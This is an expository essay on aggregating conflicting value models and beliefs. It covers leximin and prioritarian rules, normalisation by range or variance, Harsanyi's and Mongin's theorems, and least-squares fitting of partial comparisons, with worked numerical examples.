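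If only levels are comparable, a rule can order options by their lowest score. B's lowest score is 0.1, while A and C both have a lowest score of 0. The *leximin* rule breaks that tie by the second-lowest score, which is 0.5 for C and 0 for A, so the result is BCA. The political philosopher John Rawls defended a version of this rule for distributing basic goods such as income. Leximin has no obvious way to use weights, since a model that someone barely believes can give an option its lowest score as easily as any other model can.

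*Prioritarian* rules fall between these two. They transform the scores before adding them, such as by taking square roots, so that a gain counts for more when the score is low. Here the weighted totals are 6.21 for B, 5 for A and 4.83 for C. Such rules need a meaningful zero as well as comparable levels and differences. For example, adding 1 to every score before taking square roots puts A ahead of B, 13.07 to 13.00.

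In 1978, Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers proved that when levels and differences are both comparable, a rule that meets the following conditions must be either leximin or a sum, except perhaps in how it breaks ties between equal sums. The rule must satisfy a stronger form of the Pareto condition and Arrow's other requirements, and treat sources equally. Sources indifferent between all the options should not affect the result, and the source that will be best off anyway should not always get its way.

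Multiplying scores instead of adding them avoids the need to compare units. If M1's scores all double, so does every option's product, and the ordering stays the same. John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem works this way, multiplying what each party gains over having no agreement. But the scores have to be positive, because two negative scores multiply to a positive one and a single zero makes the whole product zero, as it does here for A and C. If scores can also be negative, the product rule has no satisfactory replacement. Kai-yuen Tsui and John Weymark proved in 1997 that when each source has its own ratio scale, any ordering that respects unanimity and never changes abruptly in response to tiny changes in the scores follows one source.

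### Putting value models on one scale

Value models rarely share a unit. M1's score of 1 for A and M2's score of 1 for B may show only that M1 ranks A first and M2 ranks B first. One response is *normalisation*, which rescales every model's scores by the same rule and then adds the results.

The most familiar method gives every source the same range, from 0 for its worst option to 1 for its best. The scores above already have that range, so the totals are 5 for A, 4.7 for B and 4 for C, and the result is ABC. Another method gives every source the same variance, the average squared distance of its scores from their mean. It divides each model's scores by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance. The standard deviation is 0.450 for M1 and M3 and 0.408 for M2. The totals are then 11.35 for B, 11.12 for A and 9.35 for C, so the result is BAC.

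M2's scores are evenly spaced, while M1 and M3 each put one option far above the other two. For the same range, even spacing gives a smaller variance, so equalising the variances increases M2's influence by about 10 percent relative to the others. Under range scaling, A beats B because M1 favours A by 4.5, while M2 and M3 together favour B by only 4.2. M2's added influence when the variances are equalised is enough to put B ahead.

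Sen doubted in 1970 that scaling from 0 to 1 was especially fair, because other recipes are just as symmetrical. One could give the worst option 0 and make each source's scores add up to 1, which amounts to equalising the distance from the worst option to the mean. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli asked why one shouldn't equalise the distance from the mean to the best option instead. In the example, these two proposals disagree as well:

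| What the recipe equalises | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 5 | 4.7 | 4 | ABC |
| Mean minus worst | 13.64 | 9.91 | 9.45 | ABC |
| Best minus mean | 7.89 | 9.11 | 7.16 | BAC |
| Variance | 11.12 | 11.35 | 9.35 | BAC |

Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that if utility represents nothing but preferences, range scaling is the only way to compare utility between people. He did not think this made range scaling attractive, since it treats someone who is content with cheap food and gets it as exactly as well off as someone who is satisfied only by caviar and gets caviar.

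### How the list of options changes the scale

All these methods make the ranking of two options depend on which other options are on the list. With range scaling, A beats B when C is available. If C is removed, the gap between A and B becomes each model's full range, and B beats A by 6 to 5.

Adding an option can have the same effect. Suppose option D scores −0.1 under M1 and 0 under the other two models. No option scores below D under any model. But D widens M1's range from 1 to 1.1, and rescaling that range to 1 shrinks M1's gap between A and B. B now gets 5.11 points and A still gets 5.

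Only options at the extremes can affect range scaling in this way, but any option can affect the variance. Suppose instead that D scores 0.3 under M1 and M3 and 0 under M2. No model's range changes, but M1's variance falls and M2's rises. The totals are then 12.80 for A, 11.44 for B, 9.95 for C and 5.38 for D, so adding D, which comes last, has moved A above B.

This problem extends beyond the two recipes. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* reports that no normalisation that respects unanimity and has no dictator can also satisfy IIA. Sen's theorem explains why. A recipe that works from each source's own scores adds no real comparison between sources, so it can use strength of preference only by drawing on third options.

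In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020), Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord distinguish *narrow* normalisation, which uses only the options in the present decision, from *broad* normalisation, which uses all the options someone might face. They show that narrow recipes lead to cycles. When options are compared two at a time, each recipe in the table above gives every source's preference the same size, so the result is weighted majority, which produces a cycle in the cyclic variant.

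Narrow recipes also exaggerate the influence of a source on which the options barely differ. If M3 measures commuting time and the three jobs' commutes differ by at most five minutes, stretching that difference to the full scale gives it as much influence as a two-hour difference would have. Broad normalisation avoids this because five minutes is a small part of the range of commuting times she might face.

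But broad normalisation requires her to assign a probability to every possible set of options, and to know roughly where her present options fall among all the rest. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest using the probabilities she would assign before seeing any evidence, so that the scale does not shift as she learns. They accept that few people could do this, and present it as a standard of correctness, not a procedure. A job seeker could use a cruder version by keeping the same reference list as offers come and go, such as every job she has considered in the past five years. The list would still influence the result, but she would have chosen it before knowing which offer it favoured.

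### The case for equal variance

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues are mainly concerned with moral uncertainty, and they judge methods by a *principle of equal say*. If someone finds two moral theories equally credible, the theories should have equal influence over what she does. Equal influence is hard to define.

One test of the recipes compares two theories whose scores are mirror images. On the first, nearly all acts are about equally good, but a few are terrible. On the second, nearly all acts are about equally bad, but a few are wonderful. It seems that the two theories should have equal influence. Equalising the distance from best to mean gives the first more influence, because its mean is so near the top that its scores have to be stretched. Equalising the distance from mean to worst gives the second more influence.

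Range scaling passes this test but fails another. Sophie is 99 percent confident in a form of utilitarianism on which the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. She has 1 percent credence in a theory that forbids all lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying to him. Range scaling gives both theories the same range, so lying is as bad on the second theory as condemning ten billion people to agony is on the first. It therefore requires her to tell the truth, and would do so even if her credence in the second theory were only 0.000001 percent.

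Equalising variance reduces the problem. Under the theory about lying, nearly every act falls at the top or bottom of the theory's range, which gives it a large variance, whereas under utilitarianism most acts fall near the middle. Making the variances equal therefore shrinks the lying theory's scale relative to utilitarianism's. Two less common measures of spread, the average difference between two options and the average distance from the median, do about as well in these cases.

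To choose among these measures, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give two precise definitions of equal say. Under the first, they can derive variance, range or distance from the median, depending on which reasonable assumptions they make. Under the second, they can derive variance or the average difference. They tentatively prefer variance because it is the only measure on both lists.

This is weak support for a rule that may decide what someone should do, since rival rules also follow from assumptions they call reasonable. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, by someone who worked with them on the search, calls that search a failure in a certain sense. In the running example, B leads A by about 2 percent under variance scaling, and choosing a job on that basis would be rash.

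One can also reject equal say itself, since only people can complain of unfair treatment. If a moral theory implies that little is at stake in most decisions, it seems more accurate to represent it that way. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether equal say shows how theories actually compare. They think it is still useful if there is no fact about how theories compare, or if someone wants to keep theories with enormous stakes from determining every decision. The case for equal say is weaker for a person's own values. She can often tell, without any statistics, that she cares more about A's advantage over B in one respect than about B's advantage over A in another, and that direct judgment is better evidence than the spread of her scores.

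### Criteria on different types of scale

Criteria may differ in their type of scale as well as in their unit. Pay is measured on a ratio scale, but a job seeker might have only a ranking of jobs by prestige. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, discuss many concepts that may combine different types of scale. A person's welfare, for example, might depend on pleasure, measured on a ratio scale; preference satisfaction, measured on an interval scale; and the contemplation of beauty, which perhaps can only be ranked.

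When some criteria give scores and others only rankings, one could reduce the scores to rankings or turn the rankings into Borda scores. Hedden and Nebel find the first option wasteful and the second arbitrary. From 1996 on, the mathematician Anna Khmelnitskaya asked whether a rule could use each criterion without converting it. Her theorem concerns criteria that fall into two or more groups, with no comparisons between groups. Its conditions are close to Arrow's, plus *continuity*, which requires that if one option ranks strictly above another, a small enough change in the scores never reverses their order. If a rule meets these conditions, one group alone determines the result, and the others do not even break ties. If the criteria within that group cannot be compared with each other either, a single criterion determines the result.

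A simplified case shows how this comes about. Suppose a woman scores each job by how much more or less it pays than her present one, and by how much more or less interesting it is:

1. Every type of scale in the theorem permits multiplying one criterion's scores by any positive number and leaving the other's alone. So all the jobs that pay more but are less interesting must compare with her present job in the same way.
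2. They can't all tie with it, because some of them are better than others on both criteria.
3. Suppose they are all better. Then a raise of one dollar makes up for any loss of interest, however large.
4. By continuity, shrinking the raise to nothing can't suddenly make the job worse than her present one. So interest does not count even between jobs with the same pay.

If the jobs are all worse, the same argument shows that only interest counts.

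Dropping continuity would allow one criterion to take priority, with the others used only to break ties. Hedden and Nebel consider this too extreme for most concepts. They cite the philosopher David Lewis, who held that the laws of nature belong to the true system with the best balance of simplicity and strength (how much it tells us about the world). The laws would be mere truths of logic if simplicity had priority, and a complete list of facts if strength did. Rules that violate continuity need not give one criterion priority in every case, but Hedden and Nebel show that the remaining conditions still force some abrupt trade-offs.

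Knowing exactly how the options score does not help much either, although Susan Hurley's argument about values might suggest that it would. Sen's requirement still links the one true profile to all its rescaled versions. If the options are varied enough, Khmelnitskaya's theorem holds again once we add *strong neutrality*, which here means that only the scores matter. This condition is easier to accept than earlier versions of neutrality because it takes the size of differences into account. Michael Morreau suggested that simplicity might matter more in physics than in ecology, which would violate strong neutrality. Hedden and Nebel reply that such a difference would show that scientists had not yet found the most basic criteria.

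They also do not want to compare criteria directly. Asking whether a person is more courageous than she is honest seems nonsensical to them, and the question is even harder if the two traits are measured on different types of scale.

### Changing the unit and changing the world

Hedden and Nebel think the mistake is in the requirement about rescaling. Suppose two people measure some boxes, and one writes down numbers twice as large as the other's. They may disagree about the size of the boxes, or one may be using half inches and the other inches. Sen's framework can't distinguish these cases, because a profile contains numbers without their units. Morreau and Weymark had made this point in 2016.

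A change of unit should not affect the result, but a change in the boxes might. In the proof above, multiplying pay by 1/10,000 turned a raise of $10,000 into a raise of $1. That would be harmless if pay were just being stated in a larger currency unit. But the proof used it to compare two different jobs, and someone can reasonably accept a duller job for $10,000 more and refuse it for only $1 more.

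Their solution, which builds on Nebel's earlier work, is to give the rule quantities, such as 5 kilograms, instead of bare numbers, such as 5. A rule can then divide each raise by a fixed amount of money and each loss of interest by a fixed amount of interest, and add the results. Switching from dollars to cents multiplies the numbers for both the raise and the fixed amount by 100, so the result stays the same. Such rules meet all of Khmelnitskaya's other conditions without letting one criterion dictate.

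In this framework, her requirement about rescaling becomes the claim that certain real changes never affect the result. Some might still defend that claim, for instance by arguing that quantities are nothing more than their ratios to one another. But it is much more controversial than the claim that pounds and kilograms should give the same answer. Hedden and Nebel hold that their reply also works against Arrow's theorem.

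The argument shows that sensible rules exist, but it doesn't establish which one to use. Someone still has to decide how much interest is worth $10,000, though people often have views about this. The argument is less helpful for a value model whose 0.1 never measured any quantity, because there is nothing to hold fixed.

### Grades

Grades contain more information than rankings but do not require anyone to measure strength of preference. If one voter grades X good and Y acceptable, and another grades X good and Y terrible, their rankings are the same but their grades differ. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed in 2007 that voters grade every candidate on a common scale. Each candidate's collective grade is the median, so a candidate graded good, acceptable, acceptable, terrible and terrible gets acceptable.

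The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that median grading meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades, if the number of voters is odd. Each option's collective grade depends only on the grades voters give that option, so the result is an ordering, and a third option can't affect how two others compare. If every voter grades x above y, x's median grade is higher than y's. No voter is a dictator, because the others can grade two options in a way that makes the collective order the opposite of that voter's.

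Suppose the three models grade their options as follows, counting each unit of weight as one voter:

| Option | M1 (5) | M2 (4) | M3 (2) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Excellent | Terrible | Terrible | Terrible |
| B | Poor | Excellent | Poor | Poor |
| C | Terrible | Acceptable | Excellent | Acceptable |

The result is CBA, which none of the earlier rules gave for the original example. C comes first even though models with 9/11 of the weight rank B above C. The median does not depend on how far the other grades are from the middle, so M1's low grade for C makes no difference once six of the eleven units of weight are on grades of acceptable or better.

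This result depends on how strictly each grader applies the grades. Suppose M1's builder grades more harshly than the others, so that what she calls poor they would call good. If she adopted their standard, B would have four grades of excellent, five of good and two of poor. Its median would then be good, and B would come first, even though M1's ranking and its assessment of the jobs had not changed.

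Balinski and Laraki insist that voters share a "common language" of grades, but they do not define it precisely. They need one because, as Morreau proved in 2016, if people's thresholds for awarding each grade may differ widely, a profile of grades contains no more information than the rankings behind it, and a close relative of Arrow's theorem applies. Shared thresholds are themselves a way of comparing levels between sources. They may be easier to achieve when one person does all the grading. Someone choosing a job, for example, could grade its pay, interest or distance as acceptable only if she would be willing to put up with that level for years.

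## Combining sources that disagree about facts as well as values

The argument for combining utilities by a weighted sum comes from Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955).

His theorem assumes that every source assigns the same probabilities, as people do for a fair coin, but real sources often disagree. Two partners thinking of moving may expect different things of the new town. Two value models fitted to what a person said in different years reflect the expectations she had in those years. When sources disagree like this, even a preference they all share can be a poor guide.

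### Harsanyi's theorem

A *lottery* is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. A source obeys *expected utility theory* if we can assign utilities to the outcomes so that the source always ranks lotteries by their average utility. These utilities are on an interval scale.

The theorem has three conditions:

- every source obeys expected utility theory, with the same probabilities;
- the combined ranking obeys it too, with those probabilities;
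- *Pareto indifference*: if every source is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the combined ranking.

If U1 to Un are the sources' utilities and W is the combined utility, there are then numbers a1 to an and b such that, for every lottery,

W = a1U1 + a2U2 + … + anUn + b.

The idea of the proof is simple:

1. For each lottery, list the expected utilities that the sources give it. If two lotteries have the same list, every source is indifferent between them, so W is the same for both. W therefore depends only on the list.
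2. Now toss a coin to decide between two lotteries. Each source's expected utility for this gamble is halfway between its expected utilities for the two lotteries, and so is W. The same holds for any other probability of getting one lottery or the other.
3. So whenever the list moves along a straight line, W changes at a constant rate. A function that always does this is a weighted sum plus a constant.

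Harsanyi's theorem is consistent with Sen's proof that interval scales alone are not enough to avoid Arrow's impossibility result. Harsanyi's theorem concerns a single profile and does not limit how the weights may change from one profile to another.

It also leaves the weights open. A rule that copies M1 meets Pareto indifference, and so does one that reverses M1, which gives M1 a negative weight. To get positive weights, we have to add *strict Pareto*, which requires the result to rank x above y if every source ranks x at least as high as y and at least one ranks it strictly higher. Even then, nothing fixes the size of the weights. According to Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, Harsanyi first accepted that each observer would bring her own weights. Later he proposed rescaling the utilities to make the weights equal, which is always possible but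 which no condition of the theorem supports.

Sometimes the weights cannot be worked out even from the complete combined ranking. With the original scores for M1, M2 and M3 from the last section, weights of 5, 4 and 2 rank every lottery over A, B and C exactly as weights of 17, 12 and 0 do. So we cannot tell from the ranking whether M3 was given any weight. This happens because three options are too few to determine the weights of three models.

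### Sen's and Diamond's objections

Sen objected that the numbers the formula adds might not measure anything worth adding. Suppose a woman prefers $500 for certain to an even chance of $1,000 or nothing. Her utility must then rise more between $0 and $500 than between $500 and $1,000. This may be because she dislikes risk, rather than because the first $500 matters more to her. If we cubed the expected utility of every lottery, the new numbers would rank the lotteries in the same order, but they could show a larger rise for the second $500 than for the first. Harsanyi's utilities are special only in that they let us calculate a lottery's utility as the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by probability. They need not measure how strongly she prefers something or how well off it makes her. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* reports that the philosopher John Broome calls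 the doubt about well-being "the standard objection".

Mongin and Pivato reply that Sen showed only that these utilities *might* fail to measure strength of preference. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) go further. They start with someone who already ranks sure outcomes by a utilitarian sum, and assume that she can extend this ranking to lotteries while obeying Harsanyi's conditions. Harsanyi's formula then evaluates outcomes by a weighted version of her sum. A critic can still reject this assumption, but part of the theorem holds whatever the utilities measure. The amount of M1's satisfaction that makes up for a loss to M2 does not depend on how M3 fares.

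Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the formula ignores fairness. In Mark Machina's version, a mother has one present and two children, and she can give it to the older child or toss a coin. The total utility is the same whichever child gets the present, so the formula with equal weights ranks the two options equally, although tossing the coin seems fairer. Diamond concluded that the combined ranking should not obey expected utility theory.

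Harsanyi answered that people who judge on behalf of others should meet the ordinary standards of rationality. Sen thought this begged the question, since the example tests what those standards are. Harsanyi's better reply was that a lottery has already taken place. Before anyone's identity was settled, each child had the same chance of being the older one, so giving the present to the older child is not unfair. Simon Grant and colleagues responded in 2010 that lotteries over who one is may need to be treated differently from lotteries over what happens.

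Diamond's objection is serious when a mother or a government is choosing between people. It has little force when the sources are one person's values, because values such as ambition and loyalty have no right to a fair chance.

### Adding a disagreement about facts

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended expected utility theory to cases where nobody supplies the probabilities. He showed that if someone's preferences between uncertain plans satisfy seven axioms, she acts as if she had both a utility function and her own probabilities. Two people can both satisfy the axioms and still have different utility functions and different probabilities.

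Take a couple who are thinking of moving to a small town. Let s be the state in which the town grows quickly, and let staying where they are be worth 0 to each of them. Source 1 wants a lively place and gives s a probability of 0.9. The move is worth +1 to him in s and −3 otherwise. Source 2 wants a quiet place and gives s a probability of 0.1. The move is worth −3 to her in s and +1 otherwise. Their expected utilities are

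- source 1: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6;
- source 2: 0.1 × (−3) + 0.9 × 1 = 0.6.

Both want to move. But their utilities add up to −2 whether or not the town grows, so the move is worth −2 whatever probability we give s, including 0.5, the average of their beliefs. Unequal weights can't make the move worthwhile unless one partner counts more than three times as much as the other.

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, proved that such conflicts are unavoidable for a group that maximises expected utility. They assumed that:

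- the group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on their values;
- the rule for combining beliefs respects unanimity;
- the whole procedure guarantees Pareto optimality, so the group never picks a plan when every member prefers another.

Only dictatorial rules for combining beliefs meet these conditions. Mongin and Pivato note that the conditions include a version of IIA, which links different profiles.

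Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, showed that a single profile of rankings is enough to produce an impossibility. His result for two sources assumes that both sources and the combined ranking satisfy Savage's axioms, that the combined ranking meets Pareto indifference and strict Pareto, and that the sources rank at least one pair of plans the same way. Under these assumptions, the sources can't differ in both utilities and probabilities. If we replace strict Pareto with a weaker condition, solutions exist, but the combined ranking must have the same probabilities or the same utilities as one of the sources.

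The couple's case shows why. Harsanyi's argument still implies that the combined value of a plan is a weighted sum of the expected utilities that the two people give it. He puts the probability that the town grows at 0.9 and she puts it at 0.1. With equal weights, his wishes therefore count nine times as much as hers if the town grows, and the reverse is true if it doesn't. But Savage's axioms require a ranking to value outcomes in the same way in every state. No pair of positive weights can meet this requirement unless the two share either their beliefs or their wishes.

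There are exceptions with more than two sources, and Mongin uses technical conditions to exclude them from his general theorem. Suppose two friends join the couple, one with source 1's beliefs and source 2's wishes, and the other with source 2's beliefs and source 1's wishes. The sum of all four expected utilities then ranks every plan exactly as averaged beliefs and summed utilities do, so the result satisfies Savage's axioms and respects every unanimous preference. This is possible because each friend values the move at −2.6, so the four are not unanimous about it.

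Relaxing Savage's axioms helps little. Mongin and Pivato explain that an impossibility remains even if we require only *statewise dominance*, which means preferring a plan whose outcome is better in every state. That requirement is hard to give up, and it already rules out the move, since staying is better by 2 in both states. Letting each source hold a set of probabilities doesn't seem to help either. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves an impossibility for sources that share the same set, using a variant of the Pareto condition.

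### Spurious unanimity

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) uses the term *spurious unanimity* for cases where people share a preference but have opposite reasons for it. He argues that such a preference should carry no weight, because someone who judges on behalf of a group needs reasons, and the bare fact that people prefer something is not a reason. She can look at the members' own reasons, but here they conflict. She therefore can't infer from the couple's agreement whether they should move, although moving might still be a good idea.

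Mongin shows that if two sources satisfy Savage's axioms, assign different probabilities to events, and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, they agree spuriously about infinitely many pairs of plans.

Mongin thinks the argument also applies when everyone knows the facts. Suppose a bridge will certainly bring a poor country more comfort and end its traditional way of life. One group wants only the comfort, the other wants only the old ways to end, and each thinks the bridge is worth having on balance. Mongin considers their agreement spurious too. This is less convincing, because both groups are right about what they will get. If one partner likes a town for its food and the other for its beaches, their different reasons are no objection to going there. In the main example, however, one member of the couple will be badly disappointed.

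### Respecting unanimity only where beliefs agree

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, narrow the Pareto condition so that the combined ranking must respect unanimous indifference only between plans for which all the sources agree on the probability of every outcome. To show why, they imagine two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel because each is at least 85 percent sure of winning. Society need not approve of the duel just because both men do.

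They prove that this restricted condition holds exactly when the combined utility is a weighted sum of the sources' utilities (plus a constant) and the combined probability of every event is a weighted sum of the sources' probabilities, with weights that add up to 1. The utility result is Harsanyi's theorem. The belief result is more surprising, because the condition does not involve averaging. Suppose every source gives some event a probability of one half, and the combined ranking puts outcome x above y. One plan yields x if the event happens and y if it doesn't, and another does the reverse. Every source is indifferent between the two plans, so the combined ranking must be indifferent too, and must therefore also give the event a probability of one half. The rest of the proof resembles Harsanyi's, with events in place of lotteries.

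The condition does not apply to the couple's move, because they disagree about s. Anyone who follows the theorem with equal weights will value the move at −2 and advise them to stay. But the theorem does not fix the weights, which can be zero or even negative unless we add further conditions.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, let unanimity count more often. They require only that some shared belief would justify the preference for everyone, even if no one holds it. The move fails this test too, because source 1 would want it only if the probability of s were above 3/4, and source 2 only if it were below 1/4. If source 2 lost only 0.1 from growth instead of 3, any probability between 3/4 and 10/11 would justify the move for both, and their agreement would count.

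Agreement about probabilities can still mislead when the sources have different evidence. Mongin and Pivato give an example with three states, to which two sources at first assign probabilities of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49. Source 1 then learns privately that the third state is false, and source 2 that the first is false. Each now gives the second state a probability of 0.04. Both would like to bet against it, and they agree on the prize and on their 96 percent chance of winning, so the restricted condition supports the bet. But their combined evidence shows that the second state is true, so the bet is certain to lose.

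The remedy is for the sources to share what they know before anyone combines their preferences. This often would not require a conversation. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that the sources' probabilities reveal their private evidence, here by showing which state each has ruled out. Anyone who knows those probabilities well enough to apply the restricted condition could therefore pool the evidence.

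### Combining whole plans or combining beliefs first

One can also keep the full Pareto condition and score each whole plan by adding the expected utilities that the sources give it. The move then scores 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, and the couple should go. Economists call this the *ex ante* approach because it is based on what people want before the uncertainty is resolved.

One drawback of this approach is that the combined ranking no longer satisfies Savage's axioms. For example, suppose the couple have signed a contract that they can still cancel when they learn whether the town will grow. If it will, the move is worth 1 − 3 = −2, so they should cancel, and they should also cancel if it won't. Under this approach, they should therefore sign a contract that they should later cancel whatever they learn. The approach also counts people's factual errors in the same way as their wishes, although evidence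 can show that a belief is wrong.

The *ex post* approach settles on one set of probabilities, adds up the sources' utilities for each outcome, and calculates the expected total. Here the total counts against the move. The philosophers Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse objected that no outcome is final, because each has further uncertain consequences. Source 1 values a growing town at +1 partly because of what he expects of its schools and rents, and source 2 may expect something else. Adding up their values for "the town grows" therefore mixes beliefs with values again, as combining whole plans does, but on a smaller scale. Mongin and Pivato report that the *ex post* approach can switch back and forth between two options as the outcomes are described more finely, so its result depends on where one stops. That is hardly a reason to leave beliefs and values mixed when the important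 disagreement is already clear, and they should still be separated as far as the decision requires.

The *ex post* approach also leaves open where the probabilities should come from. Averaging the sources' probabilities is the obvious method, but the result depends on whether we average before or after the sources update on new information. Suppose one source gives three states probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, another gives them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and both learn that the third state is false. The first state's probability is then 0.82 if we average before updating, and 0.69 if we update before averaging.

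A *geometric* average avoids this. With two equally weighted sources, it takes the square root of the product of their probabilities for each state, then rescales the results to add up to 1. In the example, the first state gets 0.74 in either order. Dietrich (2021) proves in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* that, given a minimal Pareto condition and continuity, a group can both obey expected utility theory and update its beliefs correctly only if it combines values by a weighted sum and beliefs by a geometric average.

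The geometric average also gets the private evidence example right, since the second state is the only one that neither source has ruled out. But every source has a veto, so if one of them wrongly gives the true state a probability of zero, the group does too.

### When one source's belief is distorted

Suppose the couple discover that source 2 took her 0.1 probability that the town will grow from an outdated report, and that current evidence supports 0.9. They are also considering a shop in the town, which would be worth +1 to each of them if the town grows and −3 otherwise. Using her old probability, source 2 values the shop at −2.6.

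| Method | Move | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Add each source's own expected utility | +1.2 | −2 |
| Average the beliefs equally, then add utilities | −2 | −2 |
| Use 0.9 for both, then add utilities | −2 | +1.2 |

Combining whole plans leads the couple to a bad choice in both cases, because it does nothing to reduce the effect of her error. They would make a move that she will regret, and turn down a shop that they would both want if they knew the facts. One could correct her belief before adding up the expected utilities, but that amounts to combining beliefs first.

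The restricted Pareto condition permits both of the other methods. Its weights for beliefs are separate from its weights for utilities, so one can give source 2's belief no weight while her wish for a quiet life counts as much as before. But the condition does not require this, and it does not correct a distortion that all the sources share. If both partners had read the outdated report and given s a probability of 0.1, the combined probability would also have to be 0.1, because the weights on beliefs add up to 1. Of the three responses, only combining beliefs first lets someone bring in evidence that none of the sources has.

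Correcting a belief also requires knowing which part of a source's judgment was a belief. If source 2 were a model fitted only to a person's choices, her agreement to move could mean that she dislikes growth and doesn't expect it, or that she likes growth and expects it. Learning that growth is likely would be a reason to stay in the first case and to move in the second. As with biases in general, we can't tell from her choice alone which case it is.

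## Fitting one score to partial comparisons

The three value models in the running example rank every option, but most real ones don't. A model of how someone feels about commuting may compare two of the jobs on her list and leave out the third. Each person who judges an AI system's outputs sees only a few of the millions of pairs. A common way to combine such *partial comparisons* is to give each option a single numerical score, chosen so that the gaps between scores match the comparisons as closely as possible. The scores always yield an ordering, even of options that nobody compared. But someone has to decide what counts as a close match, which amounts to choosing an aggregation rule.

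### Armstrong's synthesis

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't reveal what someone wants. Armstrong later proposed a way to build one utility function from a person's partial preferences. He looks for these preferences in her mental models, where she imagines two situations that differ in a few respects and judges one better. Some of her preferences, such as a wish for a simple moral system, are about her other preferences and can change their weights. He aimed for an adequate result rather than an elegant one, because a tidy formula might discard things she values.

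His first method turned each partial preference into utilities over all the options, with zero for any option it didn't cover, and added them up. Suppose five comparisons, all of strength 1, favour A over B, B over C, A over C, B over D and B over E. Each gives half a point to the winner and takes half a point from the loser. A and B both end up with 1 point, although the only direct comparison between them favours A. B ties with A simply because it appears in more comparisons, and one more win, over a new option F, would put B on top.

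The method also mishandles redundant comparisons. If the only comparisons are A over B and B over C, A finishes one point above C. Adding A over C, which the other two already imply, doubles the gap.

Armstrong replaced addition with least squares. A comparison of strength 1 now counts as a claim that the gap between two scores is 1, and the method picks the scores that minimise the total squared error. Take just A over B, B over C and A over C. If x is A's lead over B and y is B's lead over C, the total squared error is

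(x − 1)² + (y − 1)² + (x + y − 1)².

The three claims can't all hold, since two gaps of 1 add up to 2. The error is smallest when x and y are both 2/3, which puts A 4/3 above C, between the 2 implied by the first two comparisons and the 1 given by the third. B's wins over D and E now place those options 1 below B and don't affect the gaps between A, B and C.

If we reverse the third comparison, so that C is ranked above A, the comparisons form a cycle. For any set of scores, the gaps around a cycle add up to zero, but the gaps in these comparisons add up to 3. The best fit gives A, B and C the same score, with a squared error of 3. Someone indifferent between all three would get the same scores with no error, so anyone who reports the scores should report the error too.

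In Armstrong's full method, a source's weight sets both the target gap between two options' scores and how much an error in fitting that gap counts. (He also averages each source's errors over the pairs it compares, so that a source doesn't dominate by covering many pairs.) Suppose one source prefers A to B with weight 2 and another prefers B to A with weight 1. The method minimises 2(g − 2)² + (g + 1)², where g is A's lead, and g comes out as 1. If errors counted equally, g would be 1/2. Armstrong's reason for using the weight twice is that people usually care less about getting their way when a preference is slight. But someone can be completely sure that one job is very slightly better than another, and this method would give that judgment almost no influence.

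Another difficulty is that least squares determines relative scores only for options connected by a chain of comparisons. If the only comparisons are A over C and B over D, nothing relates A to B. Armstrong shifts the scores so that each connected group has the same average, which makes A and B equal and puts both above C and D. If A and C are excellent jobs and B and D are terrible ones, this method wrongly ranks B above C. It would be safer to return two separate rankings.

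Extending a preference to new cases can also take more than fitting a score to existing comparisons. Someone may value happy conscious lives without knowing which creatures or machines are conscious. She then can't say how her preference ranks two worlds full of unfamiliar minds, and she can't find out by averaging the comparisons she has already made.

### The part no score can fit

Statisticians use the same idea for rankings. In 2011 Xiaoye Jiang, Lek-Heng Lim, Yuan Yao and Yinyu Ye published *HodgeRank*, which fits scores to pairwise comparisons by least squares, giving more weight to pairs with more comparisons. It then analyses the error, which consists of cycles.

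In the running example, suppose each unit of weight counts as a gap of 1 in favour of the preferred option. The average gap for each pair is then the margin divided by 11. B leads A by 1/11 and C by 7/11, and C leads A by 1/11. The best-fitting scores are −2/33 for A, 8/33 for B and −6/33 for C.

| Pair | Average claim | Fitted gap | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's lead over B | −3/33 | −10/33 | 7/33 |
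| B's lead over C | 21/33 | 14/33 | 7/33 |
| C's lead over A | 3/33 | −4/33 | 7/33 |

The fitted scores leave the same amount over on every pair, running in a circle from A to B to C and back to A. No scores can reproduce this leftover part, which accounts for 32 percent of the sum of the squared average claims, even though pairwise majority produces an ordering here. In the cyclic variant, the share rises to 68 percent. With more options, the leftover part can also include longer loops, as when someone compares A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A, but never A with C or B with D.

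The fitted ranking is BAC, the Borda result. The two methods agree whenever the data cover every pair equally, because each option's fitted score is then proportional to its wins minus its losses. Least squares therefore extends the Borda count to incomplete data.

### Other measures of error

In 2022 Roger Lera-Leri and colleagues proposed a method for combining people's value systems that raises the errors to a power p instead of always squaring them. They presented the choice of p as a choice between ethical principles, from utilitarian to egalitarian.

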